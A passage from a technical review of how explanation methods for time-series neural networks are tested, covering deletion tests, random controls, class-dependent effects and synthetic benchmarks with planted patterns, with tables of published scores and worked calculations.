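| Residual CNN, inverse | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
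| Residual CNN, reversed segment | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Residual CNN, segment mean | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.04 |

The inversion results on the small CNN are no evidence for any of the explanations. Inversion guided by saliency, DeepLIFT and SHAP causes losses of 0.45 or 0.46, but inverting random readings also causes a loss of 0.45, as the last column shows. The inserted values are probably responsible. UCR series usually average zero, and in such a series the average inverted reading is as high as the tallest peak, so the network receives dozens of new peaks whose position hardly matters.

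Altering segments distinguishes the explanations from chance more clearly. On the small CNN, averaging random segments lowers performance by 0.10, while averaging important ones lowers it by at least 0.29 for every method except LIME. The comparison may slightly favour the random segments, because they can cover more of the series. If every selected reading starts a segment of ten, 50 consecutive readings alter only 59 readings, whereas 50 scattered ones can alter nearly the whole series.

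Schlegel and colleagues conclude that SHAP "works robust for all models". Their best evidence is that SHAP beats the random control in all twelve rows, which no other method does, though its lead in one row is only 0.01. The table doesn't show that SHAP was generally the best method. On the small CNN, it comes third or fourth of the five methods for every alteration except inversion. Over all twelve rows, the average loss is 0.32 for SHAP and 0.30 for LRP, and the paper doesn't report the spread between datasets needed to judge whether this difference is meaningful. It also doesn't state which version of SHAP or which replacement value the researchers used.

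DeepLIFT's drop of 0.00 on the LSTM is unlikely to come from a poor ranking, because even random changes lowered performance by up to 0.23, and DeepLIFT would have had to select harmless readings in almost every series. More likely, the test altered no readings. If DeepLIFT returned the same relevance for every reading, none would exceed the 90th percentile, and the network would receive the original series. Such a software failure is plausible, since DeepLIFT was not designed for the multiplications at an LSTM's gates. The paper instead lists DeepLIFT among the methods that work better with specific architectures.

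LIME does worse than the random control in eight of the twelve rows. Schlegel and colleagues suspect that a series has too many readings for LIME's linear model.

*XAI Methods for Neural Time Series Classification* (Šimić, Sabol and Veas, 2020), a review published the next year, reports which methods caused the largest drop on each type of network but leaves out the random control, the drop caused by random changes. It also calls LIME the worst method on every network, although DeepLIFT scored lower on the LSTM.

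### Lost information or an unfamiliar signal

A general objection to deletion tests applies especially strongly to inversion. A network learns from intact signals, so an altered signal is unlike anything in its training data. Accuracy may therefore fall because the signal is unfamiliar rather than because information was removed.

A random control partly addresses this objection, because random changes also produce strange signals. But setting a peak to zero distorts the signal far more than setting a reading near zero to zero. If an explanation simply marks the peaks, deleting them could therefore do more damage than deleting random readings, even if the network doesn't use the peaks.

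Retraining is a more thorough answer because it makes the network familiar with the gaps. In ROAR, which Hooker and colleagues introduced for images in 2019, researchers remove the inputs that an explanation marks as important from both the training and the test data, train a new network and measure its loss of accuracy. Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022) object in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification* that the new network may not use the same inputs as the old one. Suppose two sensors carry the same information and the original network uses only one. After that sensor is removed, the new network can learn to use the other and lose no accuracy, so a correct explanation would fail the test.

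*SHAPEX* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) replaces a removed segment with a straight line between its two ends, which avoids jumps at the edges. But the line still shows whether the signal rose or fell across the segment. If a network relies on that overall slope, its output may hardly change, even though the explanation marked the right place.

*Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification* (2024) replaces the marked readings in several ways, including with constant values and random noise. It then measures the loss of accuracy in a committee of independently trained classifiers, so the result depends less on any one network or replacement. But a loss in those classifiers shows only that the marked readings carry information about the class, and the network being explained may still use something else.

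### Training on corrupted signals

Turbé and colleagues prepared the network for the deletion test by training it on altered signals. In every training batch, they replaced between 0 and 80 percent of the readings with random noise, in blocks of up to seven readings. The deletion test inserts the same kind of noise. Papadeas and colleagues used this procedure, called InterpretTime, in their study of SHAP, but without the special training.

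The test measures the relative fall in the probability of the predicted class. If the probability drops from 0.8 to 0.2, the relative fall is (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.75. Turbé and colleagues plotted this fall against the share of altered readings and took the area under the curve, which is large if altering a few readings causes a large fall.

They compared six methods on a bidirectional LSTM, a CNN and a transformer, using FordA, a set of 6,877 ECGs and one synthetic dataset. On the ECGs, the networks had to detect right bundle branch block. The table shows the areas for FordA and the ECGs.

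| Method | FordA, LSTM | FordA, CNN | FordA, transformer | ECG, LSTM | ECG, CNN | ECG, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.380 | 0.499 | 0.650 | 0.348 | 0.341 | 0.619 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.364 | 0.485 | 0.438 | 0.326 | 0.313 | 0.581 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.283 | 0.419 | 0.382 | 0.262 | 0.357 | 0.584 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.296 | 0.487 | 0.330 | 0.156 | 0.465 | 0.539 |
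| DeepLIFT | 0.248 | 0.483 | 0.309 | 0.165 | 0.280 | 0.441 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.207 | 0.247 | 0.272 | 0.099 | 0.025 | 0.150 |
| Random | 0.181 | 0.214 | 0.248 | 0.088 | 0.047 | 0.156 |

Shapley value sampling and KernelSHAP estimate the same quantity, but sampling comes first in five of the six columns, while KernelSHAP is the worst method in all six and falls below the random control in two. KernelSHAP probably used too few sampled combinations for hundreds of separate readings. The gap between the two methods makes the 2019 conclusion about SHAP even harder to interpret, because it could apply to one version and not to another. KernelSHAP's two scores below the random control also contradict Turbé and colleagues' statement that altering the top-ranked readings always does more damage than altering random ones.

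The special training exposes the network to noise, but the test inputs can still differ from the training data. Training noise lands at random positions, while the test puts it where relevance is highest, perhaps on every peak at once, a pattern that will rarely have occurred in training. The training may also change what the network learns, since coping with up to 80 percent noise favors using many readings instead of a few. Researchers who want to explain an existing network would have to train a new one, the drawback Turbé and colleagues see in ROAR.

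Turbé and colleagues also tested whether relevance values are proportional to the readings' effect on the prediction. If they are, altering readings that hold 30 percent of the positive relevance should produce 30 percent of the total fall in probability. None of the methods showed this proportionality. A reading with a relevance of 0.2 should therefore matter more than one with 0.1, but not necessarily twice as much. One reason could be that the methods split a joint effect between readings, while altering just one of them can remove the whole effect.

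On the ECGs, the map from Shapley value sampling showed a network relying almost entirely on one of the 12 leads, although doctors also use criteria from other leads. This may be a weakness that the network's accuracy doesn't show, and the deletion results are a reason to take the map seriously.

### What an average can hide

An average fall in probability of 0.66 could mean that the probability falls by about that much for every series. It could also come from four series with falls of 1.00, 0.98, 0.62 and 0.04, where deletion had almost no effect on the last one.

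In *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods*, Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo (2024) replaced the 15 percent of readings that DeepSHAP ranked highest in a synthetic dataset. The average result was 0.66, but the effect varied between series. The probability fell sharply when these readings lay together in the short wave that distinguished the classes, but hardly changed when they were scattered over the whole signal.

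Wei and colleagues use skewness and kurtosis to describe the spread of the falls. Skewness is negative if most series have large falls and a few have much smaller ones. Kurtosis is high if the falls cluster tightly with few exceptions. A reliable method should have strongly negative skewness and high kurtosis. However, kurtosis should be read together with the average fall, because it is also high when the falls cluster near zero, as happened with KernelSHAP.

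On 20 public datasets, DeepSHAP was the best and most consistent method for CNNs, as was Shapley value sampling for bidirectional LSTMs and transformers. KernelSHAP had the lowest average score in every case. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP worked well on LSTMs and transformers for some datasets and poorly for others.

A small fall after deletion can mean that the explanation is poor, but it can also mean that the series lies far from the boundary between two classes, where the network may classify it correctly even after losing important readings. Wei and colleagues tested this by training a transformer to give better calibrated probabilities. The falls became more consistent, but the ranking of the methods stayed the same. The test can therefore still compare methods, but a doctor looking at one patient's ECG couldn't tell which of the two reasons explains a small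 fall.

### Measuring the effect on a forecast

A forecast has no class score that could fall, so Ozyegen, Ilic and Cevik (2020), in *Evaluation of Local Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting*, adapted two measures from text classification. The first averages the change in the forecast f as the top K inputs are replaced one after another:

AOPCR = (1/K) Σ_k [ f(original) − f(top k inputs replaced) ]

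The other measure, APT, is the percentage of inputs that must be replaced before the forecast changes by a set amount, here 10 percent. Suppose a network forecasts 0.50, and replacing the top one, two and three of 300 inputs lowers this to 0.47, 0.44 and 0.41. The changes are 0.03, 0.06 and 0.09, so AOPCR is their average, 0.06. The forecast falls by more than 10 percent, to below 0.45, at the second replacement, so APT is 2/300, or 0.7 percent. A good explanation has a high AOPCR and a low APT.

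Ozyegen and colleagues replaced inputs with values drawn at random from the same feature, repeated this many times and averaged the results. They tested an LSTM, a simple feedforward network and a model made of decision trees on household electricity use and Rossmann drug store sales. They used two explanation methods, SHAP (DeepSHAP for the LSTM) and omission, another name for occlusion. Omission replaced an input with its average over either the whole series or the current window. The table gives the LSTM results for inputs that raise the forecast.

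| Method | Electricity, AOPCR | Electricity, APT | Sales, AOPCR | Sales, APT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.114 | 14.1% | 0.095 | 11.7% |
| Omission, series average | 0.086 | 13.0% | 0.085 | 9.3% |
| Omission, window average | 0.069 | 13.2% | 0.070 | 16.0% |
| Random | 0.000 | 52.3% | 0.000 | 36.2% |

On both datasets, SHAP scores best on AOPCR and omission with the series average scores best on APT. The two measures cover different parts of the ranking: AOPCR uses only the top K inputs, which Ozyegen and colleagues set to 10, about 1 percent of the 1,008 inputs in an electricity window, while APT usually depends on far more. AOPCR is therefore more useful for identifying a few decisive inputs, and APT for checking whether the whole ranking is sound.

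The random control for AOPCR is weak because AOPCR averages signed changes in the forecast. Random replacements raise the forecast about as often as they lower it, so their changes tend to cancel. An explanation can beat this control just by separating inputs that raise the forecast from inputs that lower it. The random APT values don't have this problem and are more informative.

Omission did little better than random order on the feedforward network, the least accurate of the three models. On the sales data, it needed to replace 81 percent of the inputs to pass the threshold, compared with 84 percent for random order and 63 percent for SHAP. Omission removes one input at a time, so it can miss inputs that matter only in combination.

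### Six measures and no overall winner

In *Don't Get Me Wrong*, Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022) combined a deletion test with five other measures. They applied nine attribution methods to two kinds of CNN on six public datasets. They left LSTMs out of this part because in preliminary trials their explanations were noisy or vanished. This is consistent with the zeros that DeepLIFT returned in 2019. The table summarises five of the measures.

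| Measure | A high score means | Did well | Did badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanity | The explanation changes when the network's weights are randomised | Gradient saliency, integrated gradients, LIME, KernelSHAP | LRP, guided backpropagation, guided Grad-CAM |
| Faithfulness | The prediction worsens when averages replace the top readings | Grad-CAM, guided Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients |
| Sensitivity | The most and least likely class get different explanations | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients, guided backpropagation |
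| Robustness | Slight noise barely changes the explanation | LRP, Grad-CAM, KernelSHAP | Gradient saliency, LIME, SmoothGrad |
| Stability | Series of the same class get similar explanations | Guided Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad, LIME, KernelSHAP |

The sixth measure, localisation, applies to networks that label every time point. It checks whether the relevance falls inside the labelled segment.

No method leads on every measure, and scores on different measures are almost uncorrelated. This doesn't mean the methods are equally good, because only the sanity and faithfulness measures test the link between the explanation and the network. Löffler and colleagues warn that sensitivity, stability and localisation mean little unless the explanation is faithful.

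Löffler and colleagues' two versions of the deletion test also rank explanation methods differently. The first replaces single readings in order of relevance, and the second replaces a connected stretch around the most relevant reading. Grad-CAM and guided Grad-CAM did best on single readings but scored relatively low on connected stretches. They suspect that the important readings in many datasets don't form one cluster, so replacing a single stretch would leave much of the evidence intact.

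Some of these results conflict with earlier ones. Grad-CAM did worst in Arends and colleagues' deletion test on ECG networks, and LRP passed the random-weight check on simulated brain signals. The studies used different networks, data and measures of similarity, so the conflicting results aren't necessarily wrong, but a method's score doesn't carry over from one study to another. In *ExplainTS*, Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa (2026) note that most studies train their own networks, which makes it nearly impossible to tell whether a difference in scores comes from the explanation method or the network.

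The way a network is trained can also change the score. Löffler and colleagues trained CNNs with dropout, which switches off random units during training, and with penalties on large weights. At similar accuracy, a little dropout led to better scores on single readings than the penalties did. The researchers had expected this because dropout makes a network rely less on individual features.

### When the test works for one class only

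Averages over a whole dataset can also hide a difference between its classes. In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) tested five attribution methods on two kinds of CNN and four UCR datasets. They used 300 test series per class and compared six replacement strategies, including zeros, noise and local averages, as well as constants from −2 to 2.

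They altered up to half of each series in small steps, once starting with the most relevant readings and once with the least relevant. The degradation score is the average gap between the two curves of predicted probability. If the probability is 0.3 after altering the most relevant readings and 0.8 after altering the same number of the least relevant, the gap at that step is 0.5. A score near zero means the order makes little difference. Like a random control, this comparison accounts for the harm that replacing readings does regardless of where they are in the signal.

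On FordB, occlusion scored reasonably well on average, but nearly all of the effect came from one class. Scores for the other class stayed close to zero with every named replacement strategy. Baer and colleagues suspect that a network can associate the replacement value with a class. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* examines this mechanism in synthetic data. If a stretch of zeros pushes the network toward class 0, inserting zeros into a class 0 series supports the prediction, even if the explanation marked exactly the right readings.

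To make such differences visible, they subtract a penalty from the average score. For two classes, it is

adjusted score = average score − α × ½ × |score of class 1 − score of class 0|

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the test works perfectly for class 1, with a score of 1, and not at all for class 0, with a score of 0. The average is 0.5, which looks moderately good. With α = 1, the penalty is also 0.5, so the adjusted score is 0.

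If both classes have equally many series and α is 1, the adjusted score equals the lower of the two class scores. For scores of 0.4 and 0.1, for example, it is 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.1. We can therefore estimate the score for each class from the published figures, as the table does for occlusion on InceptionTime, one of the two CNNs.

| Dataset and replacement | Average score | Adjusted score | Approximate scores of the two classes |
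|---|---|---|---|
| FordA, zero | 0.205 | −0.001 | 0.00 and 0.41 |
| FordB, noise | 0.182 | 0.026 | 0.03 and 0.34 |
| Wafer, zero | 0.278 | 0.016 | 0.02 and 0.54 |
| Wafer, local average | 0.058 | 0.028 | 0.03 and 0.09 |

The replacement strategies with the best average scores often have the largest differences between classes. On Wafer, zeros seem far better than local averages before the penalty is applied, but rank below them afterward. A researcher who tries several replacement values and keeps the one with the highest average may therefore be choosing the test whose results differ most between classes.

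This matters even more when the classes differ in size. In the Wafer test data, 89 percent of the series belong to one class. With class scores of 0.54 and 0.02, the average over all series would be about 0.48 if the test worked for the large class and about 0.08 if it worked for the small one, even though the explanations would be equally good in both cases.

The penalty detects a one-sided result but not its cause. If a network predicts "no anomaly" whenever it finds no anomaly, deleting inputs may barely change that prediction, so the test would fail on that class whatever the explanation marked. The penalty would then lower the explanation's score because of a weakness in the test.

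The penalty averages the differences over all pairs of classes, so a single failure can have little effect on it when there are many classes. If six classes score 0.3 and a seventh scores 0, the average is 0.26 and the adjusted score is still 0.21. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may understate class differences in their one dataset with seven classes, where most scores fell less than on the other datasets.

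No constant replacement value worked best in every case. On FordB, the adjusted score for occlusion on InceptionTime was 0.039 when readings were replaced with 0.5, 0.015 with zero and −0.076 with −1. Baer and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison of 16 replacement strategies by Schlegel and Keim, in which the predicted class changed for at most about 60 percent of the series on most datasets. Baer and colleagues suggest that class dependence could explain why the prediction never changed for so many series.

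They recommend reporting scores separately for each class and testing each series with several replacement values that push the prediction towards different classes. Reporting scores by class requires no further runs of the network, because the test already produces a score for every series.

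## Synthetic signals in which the right answer is known

If a prediction doesn't change in a deletion test, the explanation may have marked the wrong readings, or the replacement may have left the evidence intact. Researchers can tell these cases apart more easily if they build the signals themselves and put the difference between the classes in a known place. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) uses this approach on 70 datasets and shows that explanations often mark the right moments but the wrong channels.

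### A box in a grid of 2,500 readings

Each signal in the benchmark has 50 channels, which Ismail and colleagues call features, and 50 time steps. The researchers first fill the signal with background values unrelated to the class. They then choose some of the readings, often a rectangular box, and add 1 to each for one class or subtract 1 for the other.

There are seven kinds of background, including pure noise, noisy sine waves and series in which each value depends on the one before. Ismail and colleagues combined them with ten layouts:

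- **Boxes (four layouts):** The box covers more than 35 percent or less than 10 percent of the grid, and it either stays in the middle or moves from signal to signal.
- **Rare patterns (four layouts):** The planted readings cover most channels for a short time, or a few channels for most of the time. They make up less than 5 percent of the grid and either stay in place or move.
- **Positions (two layouts):** The class depends on where the planted readings are, in time or among the channels, and not on whether they are raised or lowered.

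The researchers trained LSTMs, transformers and temporal CNNs (one-dimensional CNNs designed for long sequences). They applied ten attribution methods and a random control, and reported results for networks with more than 95 percent accuracy.

### Precision and recall on a small grid

To score an attribution, Ismail and colleagues mark the highest-ranked readings that together hold a set share of the total relevance, and compare them with the planted ones:

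precision = relevance of marked planted readings / relevance of all marked readings

recall = relevance of marked planted readings / relevance of all planted readings

In the following grid of four sensors and three moments, the planted readings are in bold.

| | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor 1 | 0.10 | **0.30** | 0 |
| Sensor 2 | 0 | **0.20** | 0 |
| Sensor 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
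| Sensor 4 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |

Marking 55 percent of the relevance selects the readings with 0.30 and 0.25. Precision is then 0.30 / 0.55 = 0.55, and recall is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. Adding the reading with 0.20 brings the share to 75 percent and raises precision to 0.50 / 0.75 = 0.67 and recall to 1. Adding sensor 4 brings the share to 90 percent and lowers precision to 0.56. Ismail and colleagues repeat this for shares from 0 to 100 percent and report the areas under the resulting curves.

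They also score time and sensors separately. All the readings marked so far belong to moment 2, the only moment with planted readings, so precision over time is perfect. Precision over sensors is lower because some of the marked readings come from sensors 3 and 4, which have no planted readings.

When recall is weighted by relevance, an attribution can miss a planted reading and still have a recall of 1, because a planted reading with zero relevance adds nothing to the denominator. This would happen if the attribution gave all its relevance to sensor 1 at moment 2 and none to sensor 2. Counting readings instead would give a recall of 0.5.

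### The right moment and the wrong channels

Across LSTMs, temporal CNNs and transformers, most combinations of network and method failed to find the planted readings reliably. The typical error, as in the small grid, was to find the right time steps but give high relevance to almost every channel at those steps. Recall over the channels was therefore very high and precision very low.

The type of network affected precision and recall more than the choice of attribution method. On temporal CNNs, masking the readings ranked highest by gradient saliency or SmoothGrad lowered accuracy fastest on every dataset. On the LSTM, no method's accuracy curve clearly differed from the curve for random ranking. Ismail and colleagues conclude that LSTMs are very hard to interpret with any method. But their ten methods did not include layer-wise relevance propagation, which passed the LSTM arithmetic test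 with the LRP-all rule.

A steep loss of accuracy was also a poor sign of a correct attribution. In most cases, the methods with the steepest losses had the lowest precision and recall. This may be because a network depends heavily on a few readings, so a method can find those and still distribute the rest of the relevance badly.

To find out why the attributions confuse moments and channels, Ismail and colleagues gave the same data to an ordinary image CNN, which treats the grid as a picture. Its attributions distinguished the planted channels. They also rearranged 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits for a temporal CNN. With all 784 pixels in a single channel, the attributions were readable. With two channels of 392 pixels, or 28 channels of 28, they became much harder to interpret. The researchers conclude that the methods fail when the input has both a time axis and a channel axis,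 but do not establish the exact mechanism.

The poor scores may be partly due to the networks. The first layer of a temporal CNN combines all channels at each moment, so the network may react to channels that carry no information about the class. An attribution that marks those channels would then be faithful to the network but score badly here.

### Temporal saliency rescaling

Ismail and colleagues propose a correction called temporal saliency rescaling, which works with any attribution method:

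1. Compute the attribution for the original signal.
2. Set all channels at one moment to zero, compute the attribution again and add up the absolute changes over the whole grid. This sum is the moment's time score. Repeat for every moment.
3. At each moment whose time score exceeds a threshold, set one channel at a time to zero and add up the changes in the same way. This gives the channel scores. At all other moments, they are zero.
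4. Multiply the time score by the channel score to get the final importance of each reading.

In the small grid, sensors 1 and 3 had similar relevance at moment 2, 0.30 and 0.25. Suppose blanking the whole moment changes the attribution by 0.8, blanking sensor 1 changes it by 0.5, and blanking sensor 3 changes it by 0.1. The new scores are 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 for sensor 1, the planted sensor, and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for sensor 3, so the planted sensor now scores five times as high.

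The table shows the results for temporal CNNs, as areas under the precision and recall curves.

| Explanation | Middle box, precision | Middle box, recall | Moving box, precision | Moving box, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.328 | 0.457 | 0.229 | 0.394 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.344 | 0.452 | 0.288 | 0.435 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.300 | 0.451 | 0.247 | 0.395 |
| Gradient saliency, rescaled | 0.381 | 0.471 | 0.326 | 0.456 |

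Rescaled gradients rank first in every column, but the table has no random control. If these are the large boxes, more than 35 percent of the readings are planted, and marking readings at random would give a precision of about 0.35. If the areas are on the same scale as a single precision value, which they may not quite be, plain gradients do no better than chance and rescaled gradients only about match it.

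Rescaling also takes a lot of computation. For a grid of 50 by 50, it needs 2,550 extra attributions if every moment passes the threshold, and 300 if a tenth of them do. A variant that blanks each channel over the whole signal needs only 100. In the published NeurIPS reviews of the paper (2020), one reviewer objected that it gives no guidance on choosing the threshold.

A less obvious limitation is that the method measures changes in the attribution, not in the prediction. The toy network from the first section has slopes of 1 at point 1 and 3 at point 4 for every input. Blanking a reading never changes these slopes, so the rescaled gradients would be zero everywhere. Ismail and colleagues also found no clear improvement for SmoothGrad and GradientSHAP.

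Höllig, Thoma and Grimm (2023), in *XTSC-Bench*, tested the method independently. They generated 60 single-channel and 60 multichannel datasets in the same way and trained a residual CNN and a small LSTM on each. On both kinds of data, the plain methods were slightly better than the rescaled ones at ranking planted readings highest. Results were mixed for the share of relevance on planted readings. On single-channel data, rescaling helped gradient saliency and hurt GradientSHAP. Single-channel signals are an unfair test because they have no channels to tell apart, but rescaling should have helped on the multichannel ones.

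### A network that needs only part of the pattern

Precision and recall treat the whole planted box as the right answer, although a network may need very little of it. With pure noise as the background, a planted reading averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Its sign alone identifies the class 84 percent of the time, and the sign of the average of three such readings does so 96 percent of the time. The large box has more than 875 planted readings, so a network could meet the 95 percent accuracy requirement while ignoring over 99 percent of them. Trained networks probably use more than three readings, but not necessarily all of them.

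Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, planted objects in the centre and at the edge of images and trained a network that reached 100 percent accuracy using only the objects at the edge. An explanation that left out the centre would have been faithful to the network, but it would have scored lower on a test that counts all the planted objects as the right answer.

Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that a network may not need every planted reading. They address this with small boxes, which contain less redundant information, and with a masking test that measures which readings the network needs. They mask a reading by replacing it with a new value from the background process, which they know exactly. Each replaced reading therefore looks normal on its own, although a box with only some of its planted readings never occurs in training.

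This does not fully solve the problem, because precision and recall are still measured against the entire box. Turbé and colleagues object that the benchmark assumes the network uses all the planted information and nothing else. They add that a network can recognise a constant shift from an average, ignoring the order of the readings. Their own synthetic data require a network to combine at least two channels and learn how the signal develops over time.

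Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) generalize the objection in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*. Two networks that solve the same task differently need different explanations, but a test with one fixed answer per input scores both explanations against that same answer.

One remedy is to set the weights by hand, as Hao did for LSTMs and Zhang and colleagues did for an image network that counts coloured pixels. The right answer then describes the network itself. Zhang and colleagues use such networks only to identify unreliable methods, because a method that works on a hand-built network may still fail on a trained one.

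Another remedy is to train a network normally and measure what it uses. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) converted the outlines of computer-generated birds into time series of their distance from the centre. They then removed a part, such as the wings, converted the new outline and recorded the change in the classifier's output. This change is the part's true importance to the classifier, whether or not the classifier has learned the intended rule.

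The classifier was a linear model on top of many random convolution kernels, not an LSTM or a trained CNN. The researchers scored each method by its similarity to the true importance, where 1 is a perfect match. RISE, which averages the output over many randomly masked copies of the input, scored 0.52 and LIME 0.44. KernelSHAP scored 0.007, probably because it treated up to 1,251 time steps as separate inputs. RISE may have an advantage because the true importance is itself determined by removing parts of the input. Removing one part at a time can also miss redundant evidence. If either the beak or the tail is enough to identify a bird, removing just one changes the output little, so both appear unimportant.

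### Deletion tests and planted answers compared

*Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* compares the two kinds of test on the same signals. If both measure attribution quality, they should mostly agree. The paper also examines why deletion tests often work for only one class, as they did on several public datasets.

Each signal has one channel with 150 readings of noise and one pattern at a random position. The pattern is a constant shift, a pulse, a sine wave or a rising line. The classes contain the same type of pattern and differ in one of two ways:

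- **Amplitude:** The pattern lasts 60 readings in both classes and has twice the amplitude in class 1.
- **Length:** The amplitude is the same, but the pattern lasts 30 readings in class 0 and 60 in class 1.

This makes eight datasets. The researchers trained a residual CNN and InceptionTime on each and explained them with gradient saliency, integrated gradients and occlusion.

The location score is the area under the precision-recall curve, corrected for chance:

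corrected score = (area − planted share) / (1 − planted share)

If 40 percent of the readings are planted and the area is 0.70, the corrected score is (0.70 - 0.40) / (1 - 0.40) = 0.50. A random attribution scores about 0. As in the study of public datasets, the deletion test compares altering the most relevant readings with altering the least relevant ones. It alters them using either zeros or noise.

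Averaged over networks and methods, the location score was better for class 1 on seven of the eight datasets, while the deletion-test score was better for class 0 on six. Within each class, the rank correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29. The table gives four individual results for patterns that differ in amplitude, with zero as the replacement value.

| Network, pattern and method | Location score, class 0 and class 1 | Deletion score, class 0 and class 1 |
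|---|---|---|
| Residual CNN, sine wave, occlusion | 0.31 and 0.68 | 0.56 and 0.23 |
| Residual CNN, pulse, integrated gradients | 0.19 and 0.28 | 0.71 and −0.03 |
| InceptionTime, sine wave, occlusion | 0.22 and 0.68 | 0.42 and 0.43 |
| InceptionTime, rising line, integrated gradients | 0.45 and 0.59 | −0.01 and 0.72 |

The networks gave different results, which the averages don't show. With zeros as the replacement values and differing amplitudes, the deletion test on the residual CNN favoured class 0 in all nine combinations of method and pattern, leaving out the constant shift. On InceptionTime, it favoured class 1 in six of the nine, in agreement with the location score. The signals and replacement values were the same, so the contradiction between the deletion test and the location score must depend partly on how each network reacts to altered signals.

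The researchers' explanation is that deletion measures how sensitive the network is to the marked readings, while the location score measures whether those readings lie inside the planted window. For constant shifts, they suspect that the attributions mark only the points where the level changes, not the whole stretch. Such attributions overlap little with the window, even though those points may be all the network needs. This explains why the two tests can disagree, but not why they favour opposite classes.

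The length datasets show that the right answer can be difficult to define even in data this simple. A short sine wave and a long one look alike for the first 30 readings, and then the short one stops. The plain noise that follows is part of the evidence that identifies the short wave, but it lies outside the planted window, so a correct explanation that marked it would get a lower score.

### Composing a test with xaitimesynth

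Researchers have usually written new code for each synthetic test. Baer's *xaitimesynth* (2026) provides a Python package that generates the signals, records where the pattern is and scores attributions against that record. The user chooses a background and a pattern for each class, and the package adds them together. Backgrounds include noise, random walks, trends and seasonal waves, and patterns include peaks, troughs and pulses. Users can also supply their own functions for either. Each channel of a multichannel signal can have its own background and pattern.

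Baer's example has two classes of 100-point signals in Gaussian noise. Class 0 contains a pulse and class 1 a wave that repeats every ten points. Both have an amplitude of 3, cover 30 percent of the signal and appear at random positions. A few lines of code generate 200 training signals and 50 test signals. The user then trains a network and computes attributions with other software, since the package offers neither. It provides eight scores:

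| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| AUC-ROC | How well the attribution ranks planted readings above the others |
| AUC-PR | Precision across all levels of recall |
| Relevance mass accuracy | Share of all relevance inside the planted window |
| Relevance rank accuracy | Share of the top-ranked readings inside the window |
| Pointing game | Whether the highest-ranked reading is inside the window |
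| Normalised attribution correspondence | Average relevance inside the window, in standard deviations from the signal's mean |
| Mean absolute error and mean squared error (two scores) | Distance from an ideal attribution of 1 inside the window and 0 outside |

The two error scores depend on the scale of the attribution. A method that ranks every reading correctly but returns values around 0.001 would score almost as badly as one that returns only zeros, unless the user rescales the values first.

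Baer warns that the generation process can create unintended differences between the classes, which a network may use as a shortcut. Standardising each signal separately could create such a difference. Suppose a constant shift covers 40 percent of each signal, with a size of 1 in the first class and 2 in the second, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. After standardising, the noise outside the window has a standard deviation of 0.90 in the first class and 0.71 in the second. A network could then recognise the class without using the planted window. To check for this, a researcher could replace the window with ordinary noise in every signal after standardising and train a second network. If that network still classifies better than chance, the recorded window is not the full answer.

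### From planted patterns to real sensors

The best evidence that synthetic results carry over to real data comes from Turbé and colleagues, who ran their deletion test on synthetic signals, engine recordings and ECGs. For each type of network, the six attribution methods' scores on synthetic and real data had a rank correlation between 0.83 and 1. This is encouraging, but KernelSHAP was last every time, which raises the correlation. The comparison also covers only deletion scores, so it doesn't show that a method that finds a planted window will find what a network uses in a real recording.

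Some real datasets allow a rough check of whether an explanation highlights the right part of a signal. *Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification* uses three datasets, including one with recordings of jumps, where experts know approximately which parts distinguish the classes. These parts are known less precisely than a window planted in a synthetic signal.

In many sensor signals, the difference between classes may also not be confined to particular readings. *Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series* points out that researchers commonly assume the information in EEG and gait recordings lies in their frequencies. If two classes differ in the speed of a rhythm that runs through the whole signal, every reading belongs to the pattern, so any attribution, even a random one, has perfect precision. A benchmark of boxes and pulses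 can't show whether a method would explain a network that relies on frequency well.

The NeurIPS meta-reviewer of Ismail and colleagues' paper (2020) agreed that synthetic results may not carry over to real data, but suggested using the benchmark as a kind of "unit test". A unit test in software checks one small function, so passing it doesn't prove that the whole program works. An attribution method's failure on the benchmark is informative mainly when the planted pattern is so small that the network has to use nearly all of it.

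A researcher can make the test more relevant by planting patterns in real recordings. In a gait study, the background could be strides from healthy people, supplied to xaitimesynth through a custom function. The researcher would add a small change to the force curve in half of the strides, train the same type of network as in the main study, and explain it with the same method and settings. Placing the change first on a peak and then on a stretch close to zero would show whether the method favours peaks, as LRP with the epsilon rule did on ECGs.

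## How often studies test their explanations, and which shared tools and standards exist

By 2020, researchers had published deletion tests, random-weight checks and benchmarks with planted patterns, but most applied studies still don't use them. Saarela and Podgorelec (2024), in *Recent Applications of Explainable AI (XAI)*, found that more than 58 percent of 512 articles that applied explanation methods did not evaluate the explanations. By contrast, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, found that 58 percent of papers introducing a new explanation method did include a quantitative test. Neither figure is the share of studies that tested faithfulness.

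### Papers that introduce an explanation method

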